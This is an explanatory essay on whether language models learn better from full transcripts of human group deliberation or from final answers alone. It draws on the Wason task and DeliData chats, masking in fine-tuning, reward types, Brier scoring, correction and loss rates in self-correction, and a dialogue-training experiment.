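# Learning from human deliberation to improve AI reasoning and risk assessment

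## What a deliberation contains besides its conclusion

Deliberation is an exchange of reasons and objections in which participants may revise their judgements. Juries, hiring panels, scientific committees and teams of forecasters all deliberate. Large language models learn from text, so a developer can train one on the whole written exchange or only on its conclusion. Training on the whole exchange may not be better, because people often argue badly and a model might learn to imitate how they argue without becoming more accurate. The choice matters most when nobody can look up the answer, as with estimates of how likely a new technology is to cause a catastrophe.

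The Wason card selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966, is a small example. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing, for instance, A, 6, 7 and S. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The usual wrong answer is the A and the 6, the two kinds of card mentioned in the rule. The A is right, since an odd number on its back would break the rule. Turning over the 6 is useless, because either a vowel or a consonant on its back would be consistent with the rule. People miss the 7, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on its back.

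*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2023) collected 500 online chats in which small groups worked on this puzzle. Each participant submitted an answer alone, discussed the puzzle with the group, then submitted again. In one chat, three people with the screen names Leopard, Alpaca and Tiger were given the four cards above. Leopard had picked the 6 and the S. Alpaca had picked only the A, thinking the task allowed just one card. Tiger had picked the A, the 6 and the 7. None of them began with the right answer, and two of the three wanted to turn the 6.

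Leopard argued for turning the 6 to see whether there was a vowel behind it. Alpaca objected that the rule requires even numbers behind vowels, not vowels behind even numbers. "Actually yeah I change my answer to A and 7", Leopard replied. Tiger then gave up the 6 too, and all three settled on the A and the 7. Alpaca had not been planning to turn the 7. The final answer combined Alpaca's decisive objection to the 6 with Tiger's case for the 7, and no participant had started with both.

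Karadzhov and colleagues also score answers card by card, giving a quarter of a point for each card that a participant correctly turns or leaves alone. On that scale, Leopard's first answer gets 0, the other two get 0.75 each, and the final answer gets 1. The group's average rose from 0.5 to 1.

A deliberation record stores the first judgements, the messages, the revisions and the final answer. The DeliData records also include clicks on cards, which can reveal a change of mind that a participant never put into words. Someone who keeps only the answer "A and 7" can't tell that the 6 was tempting, why the group didn't choose it, or in what order people changed their answers. They also can't distinguish this group from one that guessed.

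Records of failure are informative too. In another DeliData chat, a participant named Beaver first proposed checking all four cards, which would at least have included the odd number. Narwhal argued that only the A was worth turning, because the other cards showed odd numbers or consonants and wouldn't help. The others found this sensible and thanked Narwhal. The participants were polite, gave reasons and changed their minds in response to them, but they reached the wrong answer. A reader in a hurry who didn't have the correct solution could easily take the chat for a good discussion.

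Even a full record needs interpretation. DeliData's annotators marked only 111 of 14,003 messages as disagreement, against 4,384 as reasoning. The first figure understates how often people disagreed, because the annotation rules give reasoning priority over other labels. Alpaca's objection to the 6, for example, counts as reasoning. Silent participants also make agreement hard to measure. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, re-examined 100 of the groups and found that about a fifth of the participants never posted a message. The share of groups that ended in full agreement is 24% if silent members are counted by their last recorded selection, and 57% if only people who posted are counted.

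### How a language model learns from text

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its first and largest stage of training is next-token prediction. In the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, to make the following sum as large as possible over a huge body of text:

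Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Training rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the next token, regardless of whether the text is true or well argued. The text also tends to contain little reasoning. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) points out that web pages often give a mathematical problem and its final answer but omit the derivation.

Supervised fine-tuning comes later and uses the same arithmetic to train the model to reproduce a smaller set of examples chosen by the developer, such as questions with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response instead of copying an example. A scoring rule gives that response a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes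 this as guess-and-check.

The choice between a discussion and its answer first appears in supervised fine-tuning, and it comes down to what the developer puts in the sum. Write x for the puzzle and y for the final answer. Answer-only training, which uses questions paired with final answers and nothing in between, minimises

−log p(y | x)

This quantity, the loss, is zero when the model is certain of the recorded answer and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. With natural logarithms it is about 1.6 when the model gives the recorded answer a probability of 0.2, and about 0.2 when the probability is 0.8. Now let m₁ to m_T be the messages of the chat in order. The loss summed over the whole transcript is

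−Σₜ log p(mₜ | x, m₁, …, mₜ₋₁) − log p(y | x, m₁, …, m_T)

Alpaca's objection now has its own term, so the model learns to raise similar objections in similar situations. But Leopard's 6 and S also has a term, so training on the full transcript pushes the model towards writing the mistake as well as the correction. In the chat that Narwhal led, training pushes the model towards a mistake that nobody corrected.

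The answer's short length makes this worse. An average DeliData chat has 28 messages of eight or nine words each, or roughly 240 words, so a three-word answer contributes little more than 1% of the terms. The answer is also easy to predict, since Leopard had already typed "A and 7" before anyone submitted it and the model only needs to copy it. When the trained model is given a new puzzle, it has no human discussion to copy from. It has to write the discussion itself, and its accuracy depends on whether the discussions it writes tend to reach the correct answer.

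Deleting the mistakes from the transcript would not help much, because the objections to them would have nothing to refer to. A developer can instead leave a mistake in the text the model reads but exclude its tokens from the loss. Engineers call this masking and commonly use it on users' requests. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, gives the example of a record with 1,000 tokens of prompt and 50 of response, where about 95% of the loss would come from reproducing the prompt if it were not masked. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a related training format, in which the model reads a question with a right or wrong first answer and learns to produce only the final answer. Masking a human discussion requires someone to decide which messages were mistakes, which is easy for the Wason puzzle and much harder for a topic such as monetary policy.

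Tsilivis and colleagues used a toy problem to study how much intermediate steps matter when they are all correct. The input is a row of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A short training example gives only the row and the product, while a long one also gives the running products, each of which follows from the one before by a single multiplication. Theorists believe that the number of examples needed to learn the product directly grows exponentially with the length of the row, and that learning from the running products takes far fewer.

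Researchers trained a small model on rows of 50 numbers, with one example in four written out at length. After about ten million examples, its single most probable response was still no better than chance. The model had learned the long method perfectly but used it only a quarter of the time, in proportion to its training text, and guessed otherwise. Its accuracy on randomly sampled responses was therefore 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%. When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 100% almost at once. Long responses were right more often than short ones, so they earned more reward and the model wrote more of them.

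That final stage worked even when only the last token was rewarded. This is an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a process reward scores the intermediate steps. Tsilivis and colleagues also tried a strict scheme similar to a process reward, which rewarded a long response only if every running product in it was correct.

In the Wason chat, Tiger correctly wanted to turn the 7 but at first gave the wrong reason, which was to see whether it had a consonant behind it. A few messages later, Tiger changed "consonant" to "vowel". An outcome reward would score both versions the same. A process reward could score the first one lower, provided that the scorer notices the error.

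The toy problem is some evidence that rewarding answers alone can draw out a good method of reasoning. However, a minority of the training text already used that method, and always without errors. Human discussions may not contain a good method or apply it correctly, so there is little basis for inferring that they would be equally good training text.

### Imitating discussions, rewarding argument, testing revision

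Learning from deliberation can mean several things that are easy to confuse. One proposal is to train models to imitate discussions, using the transcript loss above or a masked version of it. This trains the model to write what participants would have written, so any gain in accuracy would be a by-product.

A different proposal is to reward good argument. The model produces its own arguments and a scoring rule determines which ones are rewarded, so no human transcript is strictly necessary. The rule might be an outcome reward, a process reward or the verdict of a judge. In debate training, models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge's decision sets the reward. This approach depends on the scoring rule favoring sound arguments over merely persuasive ones, and Narwhal's success with the other two participants shows that listeners can mistake one for the other.

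To test how a model revises its answers, the tester records its first answer, supplies an objection or a request to reconsider, and records the second answer. The test involves no training. A model can do well on it without ever having trained on a deliberation record, or do badly after training on thousands.

Shao's study is a test in this sense, though it resembles an attempt to learn from human groups. Shao replaced each participant in the 100 DeliData groups with a language-model agent that started from that participant's first answer, and let the agents talk. Among the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51.1% reached full agreement, compared with 95.6% of their simulated counterparts when the model ran in its reasoning mode. Across all 100 groups, 84% of the reasoning-mode discussions ended in agreement on the correct cards, which would seem to be a success for deliberation.

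Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle but kept the puzzle's logic the same. The share of groups that agreed on the correct cards fell to 24.7%, while 74% agreed on a wrong answer. Memorisation of the famous original puzzle would explain the drop, but Shao does not consider it proven and notes that the reworded rule is less natural. Either way, the simulated groups agreed about equally often whether they were right or wrong, so their agreement did not indicate accuracy.

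### Scoring beliefs

Truth-tracking should replace agreement as the measure. It is the tendency to believe a claim when it is true and to drop it when it is false. Both halves are necessary, because a participant who gives way to every objection will drop true beliefs as readily as false ones, and one who never gives way will keep all of both. In either case, the quality of the objections has no effect on what the participant ends up believing.

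Many judgements, and nearly all judgements about risk, are expressed as probabilities. The first thing to check about these is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about seventy of them occur.

Calibration alone is a weak standard. Suppose that six of ten claims are true. Someone who gives 60% to every claim is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody which claims to believe. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes account of this. For each claim it squares the difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it doesn't, and then it averages over all N claims:

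Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and answering 50% every time always earns 0.25. The person who said 60% ten times scores 0.24, which is only slightly better. Someone who gave 90% to each of the six true claims and 10% to each of the four false ones scores 0.01. The second person is less well calibrated, since the claims they rated at 90% came true every time. Their score is still far better because the Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster separates true claims from false ones.

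The Brier score is also attractive as a reward because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability q and reports f should expect a score of q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which is lowest when f equals q. The score can measure a single revision too. Raising a probability from 60% to 80% changes the score for that claim from 0.16 to 0.04 if the claim is true, and from 0.36 to 0.64 if it is false.

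### The accounting of revision

For questions with right and wrong answers there is a simpler way to measure what a discussion achieved. Let p be the initial accuracy, the share of judgements that were right before anyone talked. The correction rate c is the share of initially wrong judgements that become right after discussion. The loss rate l is the share of initially right judgements that become wrong (it has nothing to do with the training loss above). Discussion adds c times the wrong judgements and takes away l times the right ones, so

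gain in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pl

Yang and colleagues derived an equivalent formula for language models that review their own answers, with one term for the ability to keep right answers and another for the ability to repair wrong ones. Take a correction rate of 0.3 and a loss rate of 0.1, so that a wrong answer is three times as likely to change for the better as a right one is to change for the worse. On 100 questions the result is:

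| Initial accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18 of 60 | 4 of 40 | +14 points |
| 75% | 7.5 of 25 | 7.5 of 75 | 0 |
| 80% | 6 of 20 | 8 of 80 | −2 points |

The same reviewer, with the same skill, raises accuracy that starts below the break-even point of c/(c + l), here 75%, and lowers accuracy that starts above it. If the two rates stay fixed, repeated rounds of revision move accuracy towards that point, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows for a model that sees only its previous answer in each round. Accuracy that starts at 40% rises to 54%, then 62.4%, and gradually approaches 75%, while accuracy that starts at 80% falls towards 75%. Real discussions may not follow this pattern, since people remember earlier rounds and run out of new objections.

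The net change in accuracy can hide how many answers changed in each direction. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked several models to reconsider their answers without outside feedback. Mistral Large improved from 9.5% to 12.5% on multiple-choice questions from an expert-level exam, but their breakdown implies that it abandoned nearly two thirds of its right answers (l ≈ 0.63) and corrected about a tenth of its wrong ones (c ≈ 0.10). Its accuracy rose only because it had so many wrong answers to correct, and some of its original right answers were presumably lucky guesses.

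On logic problems where a proposed solution is easy to check, the same model corrected about half its errors and changed only 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. The Wason puzzle is somewhat similar, because its correct answer can be demonstrated to someone who doubts it. This probably helped Alpaca's objection succeed.

Revision can also do net harm in practice. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of test questions in materials science, five models without extended reasoning improved 233 answers on review and made 342 worse. In about 70% of the cases where review made the answer worse, the model had found a fault in its original answer that was not there. The damage was greatest on easy questions, as expected from the formula, because the models had the most right answers to lose there.

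Yang and colleagues found that changing the instructions to one small model, Llama 3 8B, raised or lowered its correction rate and loss rate together. When they just asked the question again, the model corrected 29% of its wrong answers and lost 9% of its right ones, averaged over three sets of questions. An instruction to look for errors raised corrections to 49% and losses to 32%. An instruction that stressed confidence cut corrections to 15% and losses to 4%. With these averages in the break-even formula, asking again improves accuracy only when initial accuracy is below roughly 76%, and telling the model to look for errors does so only below about 60%.

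## Choosing which human deliberations to learn from

Correction and loss rates apply to human groups as well as models. A developer who trains a model to imitate transcripts needs discussions in which people dropped wrong answers much more readily than right ones. Human groups do this on some questions but not others.

### Why disagreement helps people reason

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, proposed the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that the main function of reasoning is social. People reason to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate other people's arguments. A listener who doesn't trust a speaker can still check whether the conclusion follows from things the listener already accepts. Psychologists had mostly assumed that reasoning exists to improve an individual's own beliefs, which made it puzzling that individuals often reason so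 badly.

The theory predicts that people will be biased when they produce arguments and fairer when they evaluate someone else's. A speaker who wants to persuade has little use for evidence against their own claim, but a listener loses something by rejecting a good argument as well as by accepting a bad one. Someone thinking alone therefore searches for arguments in a biased way, with no one else to criticize them. When two people disagree, each tests the other's arguments. When everyone in a group agrees from the start, members add reasons for the shared view that nobody challenges, and the group tends to become more extreme.

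*Reasoning Is for Arguing* (Mercier and Landemore, 2012) describes a study in which people who discussed a political issue with family and friends learned more facts supporting their original position. At a weekend meeting with people of other opinions, they learned more facts supporting the opposing side.

The theory's best evidence comes from demonstrable questions, such as the Wason card puzzle, whose answers can be proved to a doubter. Groups answering these questions often follow a pattern psychologists call "truth wins", in which one member understands the problem and the whole group adopts that member's answer, even if everyone else began with a different one. About 10% of people solve the Wason puzzle alone, and Mercier and Sperber report that the figure reached 80% when people worked in groups. They doubt that the others simply defer to whoever seems smartest, because general intelligence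 correlates only modestly (0.33) with success on the puzzle and transcripts show people holding out until an argument convinces them.

The evolutionary part of the theory is hard to test, and Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that such hypotheses can look like "just so" stories. A developer choosing training data can set this part aside, because the choice depends on whether people respond more to good arguments than to bad ones.

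### Arguments against confidence

A group might also adopt the right answer because the person who holds it sounds sure. A model trained on that group's transcript could then learn to defer to confident people even when they are wrong.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of confidence. They gave 42 students three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. After answering, each student read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no tone of voice or expression of certainty. Students who were wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched in 18 of 40 cases, a correction rate of 0.45.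 Students who were right and read an argument for the wrong answer switched in none of 35 cases, a loss rate of zero.

A larger online experiment used a single puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say they can't tell because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Of the 166 participants who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 switched after reading an argument for "yes", and 62 of those could then explain why. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle gave up their answer.

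People who were more confident in their wrong answers were no less likely to switch. The more confident half switched 42% of the time and the less confident half 36%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also altered the question so that "can't tell" became correct and showed new participants the same argument for "yes". Only one of the 26 who had the right answer switched to "yes", so the argument's logic seems to have mattered more than its wording.

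In a third experiment, students discussed the Linda puzzle face to face. Eleven of the 22 groups analysed had at least one member who had understood it, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single member had to persuade everyone else. In four, the most confident member had started out wrong. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%, and 39% later solved two new versions alone. The perfect score for "truth wins" depends on excluding a twelfth group, which had a correct member but rejected "yes" on the grounds that "married" and "not married" might leave out some people, such as widowers.

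Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which arguments were likely to prevail, so these results are close to a best case. Even when an answer is provable, a group can follow its most confident member instead. In an experiment they review, by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues also tested groups of ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member ended up right. On a third, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, only 8 of 13 did, and correctness predicted the group's answer no better than confidence. Children who had solved it may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate with the intuitive answer.

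### Two collections of puzzle discussions

The DeliData chats are among the few published transcripts from experiments of this kind. Karadzhov and colleagues recruited most participants through an online job site, paid them $2 plus a $1 bonus for the right answer, and encouraged them to talk for five to seven minutes. The average score rose after the discussion in 64% of the groups, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 11% to 33%.

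In 43.8% of the groups where at least one person ended with the right answer, nobody began with it. Leopard, Alpaca and Tiger were one such group. Transcripts from such groups are more interesting as training data because the correct answer could not simply have spread from one member to the rest. A somewhat larger share of their messages also gave reasons (43.8%, against 37.8% in groups where somebody had the answer at the start).

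Participants with the right answer persuade others much less often in DeliData than in the face-to-face experiments. When exactly one participant started with the right answer, that person convinced at least one other in only 35% of discussions. In 4% of all discussions, the group talked someone out of a right answer. Correct participants may have been less persuasive partly because people can pick the right cards by luck and then have no argument to offer. Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the participant could justify it. Effort probably matters too. In a pilot with only 18 groups, psychology volunteers wrote longer chats, and correct answers rose from 19% to 57%. Even the online figures exclude the least serious discussions, since Karadzhov and colleagues discarded 160 chats, about a quarter of those they collected online, because they were too short, were of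 poor quality or had too few active participants.

Karadzhov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which groups had improved from features of their discussions, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given only the proportions of reasoning, agreement and other message types, it scored 0.52. It scored 0.65 with basic statistics such as the number of messages, and 0.70 with the best combination of features. A developer who kept the chats with the most reasoning would do barely better than one who chose at random.

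The answers people gave before talking are a more useful guide. In *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) reanalysed the same 500 groups and found that those with a wider variety of first answers gained more, whether or not anyone had started with the right one. Larger groups also gained more, but group size had no further predictive value once the researchers accounted for the variety of first answers.

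Chess is a harder test, because a player can rarely prove a move right in a sentence or two. In *DeliChess*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) recorded 107 groups, averaging 3.4 members, as they worked through three puzzles with five possible moves each. Players had to do reasonably well on a screening test to take part. The researchers used a chess program to rank the moves, and scored the best move 1, the next best 0.8 and the worst 0.2. The average score rose by 0.072 after discussion, or about a third of one rank. It rose most, by 0.102, on tactical puzzles, in which a short sequence of moves wins material or the game.

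The agreement rate rose far more than quality did, from 0.55–0.65, depending on the type of puzzle, to about 0.94. One chat shows how this can happen. Lobster and Lion had chosen move 5, while Unicorn and Hamster had chosen move 1. Unicorn said that move 1 would get the knight out, and Lion replied that developing a knight was always good. When Unicorn asked Lobster about going with move 1, Lobster answered, "Ok, I'm happy". Nobody had given a reason for move 5, so the group never compared the two moves.

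There is no good case for selecting transcripts by how many questions they contain. Zhu and colleagues counted probing messages, which prompt others to propose, justify or reconsider an answer without adding new information. Groups with more of these messages did not reliably gain more, though the gains varied more from member to member. On endgame puzzles, more probing was associated with worse results. Only questions about particular moves were associated with larger gains, and the correlation was weak (0.24). These are correlations, and confused groups may simply ask more questions. The classifier that identified probing messages was also trained on the Wason chats, so it may have mislabelled some chess talk.

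### When discussion makes groups worse

Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, tested discussion on facts that participants could not derive from anything in front of them. At the University of Pittsburgh, 250 students judged whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true. They voted in groups of five, and the majority decided. Some groups could chat for up to three minutes first. Chat raised the accuracy of group decisions from 53% to 60% overall, but the effect depended on how many people had leaned the right way before the vote:

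| Statements | Individual votes, no chat | Individual votes, chat | Group decisions, no chat | Group decisions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |

Burdea and Woon call the split by difficulty exploratory, because they could not know in advance which statements would prove hard. The pattern resembles the break-even effect, in which discussion does the most harm where people start out right. But individual votes were more accurate with chat at every level of difficulty, so a high loss rate can't be the whole explanation.

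Majority voting offers a better one. It works well when people are mostly right and make their mistakes independently. If five people each vote correctly with probability 0.77, and independently of one another, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.77)³(0.23)² + 5(0.77)⁴(0.23) + (0.77)⁵ ≈ 0.92

On easy statements, the groups without chat had an advantage from combining five votes. Chat made individuals slightly more accurate but also made them vote alike. With chat, 65–70% of votes were unanimous, compared with 15–20% without it. Five people who always vote together are right only as often as one of them, so most of that advantage disappeared. Voting alike helped on hard statements, because five independent voters who are each right 33% of the time produce a correct majority only about 20% of the time, less than the 33% they would get by always voting together.

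Arguments also mattered less here than in the puzzle experiments. A group's chance of being right rose by about 27 percentage points if its most confident member had started with the right belief, and by a similar amount if its most talkative member had. The share of messages that contained facts or arguments had no detectable effect. One group had to judge the false statement that the number of unauthorized immigrants in the United States had risen since 2007. Four members each typed that they thought it was true, and the discussion ended.

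Groups can also fail because nobody mentions the decisive fact. Zhu and colleagues list this among the known hazards of deliberation and trace it to 1985 work by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus. It could happen even if nobody hides anything. Suppose that each of five members independently mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all five know will come up with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, while a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time.

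A transcript doesn't include facts that nobody mentioned, so a developer can detect this failure only by knowing what each participant knew beforehand. The Wason and chess groups don't help with this, because every member saw the same cards or board. A model trained only on those records would get little practice at drawing out what one person knows and the others don't, a skill that expert panels need when assessing a new technology.

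Conformity is also hard to see in a transcript, because people sometimes accept the majority's answer without believing it, or never mention their own. Trouche and colleagues review research by Aramovich and Larson in which people who were the only group member with the right answer tended to keep it to themselves if they weren't confident. Someone reading the transcript can mistake that silence for agreement, or a polite concession for a change of mind. Asking each participant for a private answer before and after the discussion, as DeliData does, at least shows whether their judgement changed.

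### Averaging separate discussions

If discussion makes the members of a group err together, one remedy is to hold several separate discussions. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tried this with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. People first answered eight numerical questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer, and afterwards everyone answered all eight again. In the main comparison, based on the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 individual first answers.

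Discussion brought people's answers closer together within each group but moved the groups further apart. The groups therefore made different mistakes, which partly cancelled when the researchers averaged the groups' answers. These answers were also less biased than the plain averages of the members' first answers. A second chance to think does not explain the gain, since averages improved by less than 3% on the questions that nobody discussed.

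A single group's answer, however, was no more accurate than the average of five independent first answers, and the advantage appeared only with three or more groups. This is a reason to collect several separate discussions of each question instead of one long one. *Aggregated knowledge* concerns general-knowledge questions and one-minute conversations, and Navajas and colleagues relied on participants' own reports to conclude that the groups had mostly shared arguments. They did replicate the main result in a laboratory with 20 new groups. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites *Aggregated knowledge* to support using panels of only three or four human judges.

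Mercier and Landemore describe an experiment on a task closer to risk assessment. Sniezek and Henry asked people to estimate how many Americans die from various causes, first alone and then in groups of three. The groups were more accurate than their average member, and nearly a third beat their best member. Groups did best when their members had disagreed beforehand, which was also true in DeliData.

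### What the label on a record means

Most written arguments come from places where nobody was running an experiment. Each usually comes with a label, such as a vote, a verdict or an outcome, that a developer could use as the "right answer". These labels measure different things:

| Source | What the label records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle groups | Truth, fixed by logic or closely estimated by a chess program | Narrow subjects, and everyone usually has the same information |
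| Online forums | Persuasion, through votes or, on the forum Change My View, a mark for replies that changed the poster's mind | A misleading argument can earn the same mark as a sound one |
| Peer review | Authority, through an editor's decision | A paper can be accepted and wrong, and only some findings get a later check |
| Forecasting tournaments | Truth, once the event has or hasn't happened | One outcome says little about whether 70% was a sensible forecast, and many questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament won't resolve for decades |
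| Courts | Authority, through a verdict or ruling | Juries usually deliberate in private, so the public record holds the lawyers' arguments and not the jurors' |

The categories can overlap. Burdea and Woon treated ratings from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, as the correct answers for political claims and paid participants for matching them. They used only claims rated clearly true or clearly false, but the labels were still an authority's judgements about the truth. A developer who pools such records with logic puzzles should at least keep the two kinds of label distinct, because otherwise a model could earn the same reward for predicting a fact-checker's rating as for solving a problem.

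A sensible rule is to choose the questions before the discussions. Each question should have an answer that someone can check without relying on the discussion, and participants should have privately recorded different answers before they talked. For each question that meets both conditions, the developer should keep several separate discussions in which people responded to one another's reasons, whatever the result, and mark whether each change of answer was from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

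The collection should include discussions that ended badly. Leaving them out would remove nearly all the cases in which someone gave up a right answer, so the loss rate in the collection would be close to zero however the original groups had behaved. A model trained on the remaining discussions might learn to yield to any objection, because people who yielded in them would almost always have benefited. The chat in which Narwhal persuaded the others to turn only the A should therefore be kept and marked as a failure. It can then be excluded from the text that the model learns to imitate, and used to test whether the model can identify what Narwhal got wrong.

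## Training a model on the discussion instead of the answer

After choosing which discussions to use, a developer has to turn each one into text that a model can learn to write. The steps are simple, but a careless choice at any of them can spoil the comparison between training on discussions and training on answers.

The developer should first set aside test questions, splitting the data by problem instead of by discussion. All 500 DeliData groups worked on versions of one puzzle, so a model trained on 400 of those chats and tested on the other 100 could do well by memorising which kinds of card to turn.

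The developer then cleans the record by removing personal details, putting the messages in order and adding anything relevant that happened outside the chat. For example, if a participant clicks on a different card without saying so, a line stating the new selection will help make sense of later messages. Deciding which small talk to keep is harder, because most of it is useless but an "ok" from someone who has just heard an argument may be the only sign that they accepted it.

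Each message also needs a speaker label, and each speaker must keep the same label throughout the discussion. Without labels, "turn the 6" followed by "don't turn the 6" could be two people disagreeing or one person changing their mind.

The developer then decides whether the model should learn to write the wrong turns or only read them. Give each message a weight wₜ, which is 1 if the model learns to write the message and 0 if the developer masks it. The loss for one discussion becomes

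−Σₜ wₜ log p(mₜ | x, m₁, …, mₜ₋₁) − log p(y | x, m₁, …, m_T)

If every weight is 1, this is the full transcript loss. If every weight is 0, the model only learns to read a finished discussion and state its conclusion, which is little use when it faces a new problem alone. A developer could also mask Leopard's 6 and S but not Alpaca's objection to the 6, so that the model learns to object to mistakes without learning to make them. But when the model works alone, nobody else supplies mistakes, so it would have to propose a doubtful idea itself before it had anything to object to. Masking only the mistakes that nobody corrected seems a reasonable compromise.

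The fine-tuning is routine. The developer trains the model on the examples for a few passes and stops when accuracy on separate validation problems no longer improves. The final test should include subjects that did not appear in training, because a model can learn patterns that only work on one kind of puzzle.

### Dialogues against monologues

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared training on dialogues with training on monologues about the same problems. The comparison used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

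A language model with 32 billion parameters wrote all the training text. It produced 3,600 dialogues among two, three or four invented characters, each with a stated personality and expertise. Kim and colleagues told it to make the back-and-forth realistic and avoid excessive politeness. They also told it that disagreement can help. They kept 600 dialogues that reached a correct solution, using 500 for training and 100 for validation. For the monologues, the same model wrote ordinary step-by-step solutions to the same 600 problems, also with correct answers.

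Kim and colleagues show how the two formats differ with a pair of examples about a different kind of problem. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. Dividing both numbers by 8 leaves two numbers that multiply to 14 and share no factor above 1. The monologue lists both possible pairs, (1, 14) and (2, 7), and correctly concludes that the smallest sum is 72. In the dialogue, the first character wrongly rejects (2, 7). The second replies, "Wait a second. We can't discard (2, 7) just yet", and the first concedes. Kim and colleagues did not mask any part of the dialogues, so their models learned to write the first character's mistake as well as the correction.

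They fine-tuned two small models of about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on either the dialogues or the monologues. A third version of each model had no fine-tuning. All the versions then went through 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for laying out the response properly. Conversational behaviour earned nothing. Every ten steps, Kim and colleagues tested the models on 1,024 new puzzles:

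| Model | Step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 40 | about 38% | 28% |
| Llama | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama | 150 | 40% | about 18% |

Chance in the choice of test puzzles can't explain these gaps, because with 1,024 puzzles per model, the standard error of the difference between 38% and 28% is about 2 percentage points. Chance variation in training still could, since two models trained with the same procedure can learn at different speeds, and testing on more puzzles doesn't reduce that variation.

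The advantage looks more like faster early learning than higher final accuracy, at least for Qwen. The version with no fine-tuning began near zero, reached about 58% by step 250 and eventually caught up with the version trained on dialogues. Kim and colleagues are less clear about whether the monologue versions caught up. They write in the main text that the dialogue models reached higher final accuracy, but in the caption to the learning curves they write that the two eventually converged. Learning faster early on is still useful because reinforcement learning is expensive.

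The untuned Qwen model also became more conversational without any dialogues to imitate. Another language model counted conversational behaviours in its reasoning traces (the text it wrote before each answer). Questions followed by answers increased first, and then changes of approach and conflicts between ideas. Changes of approach peaked around step 160 and then declined. Attempts to reconcile conflicting ideas hardly increased. Rewarding correct answers was apparently enough to produce much of the style that the dialogues were meant to teach.

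But the style doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Kim and colleagues give a trace from step 120 as an example of the new behaviour. The model is trying to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. It calls itself "we", writes that it has had no luck and suggests trying negative numbers. After eight failed attempts it concludes that the puzzle might be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14 is a solution.

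### What the dialogue experiment can't settle

The main limitation is that a model wrote the dialogues, so the experiment compares two forms of model-written text and provides no evidence about the content of human discussions. It also included no model trained on answers alone, so it can't show how much either form adds.

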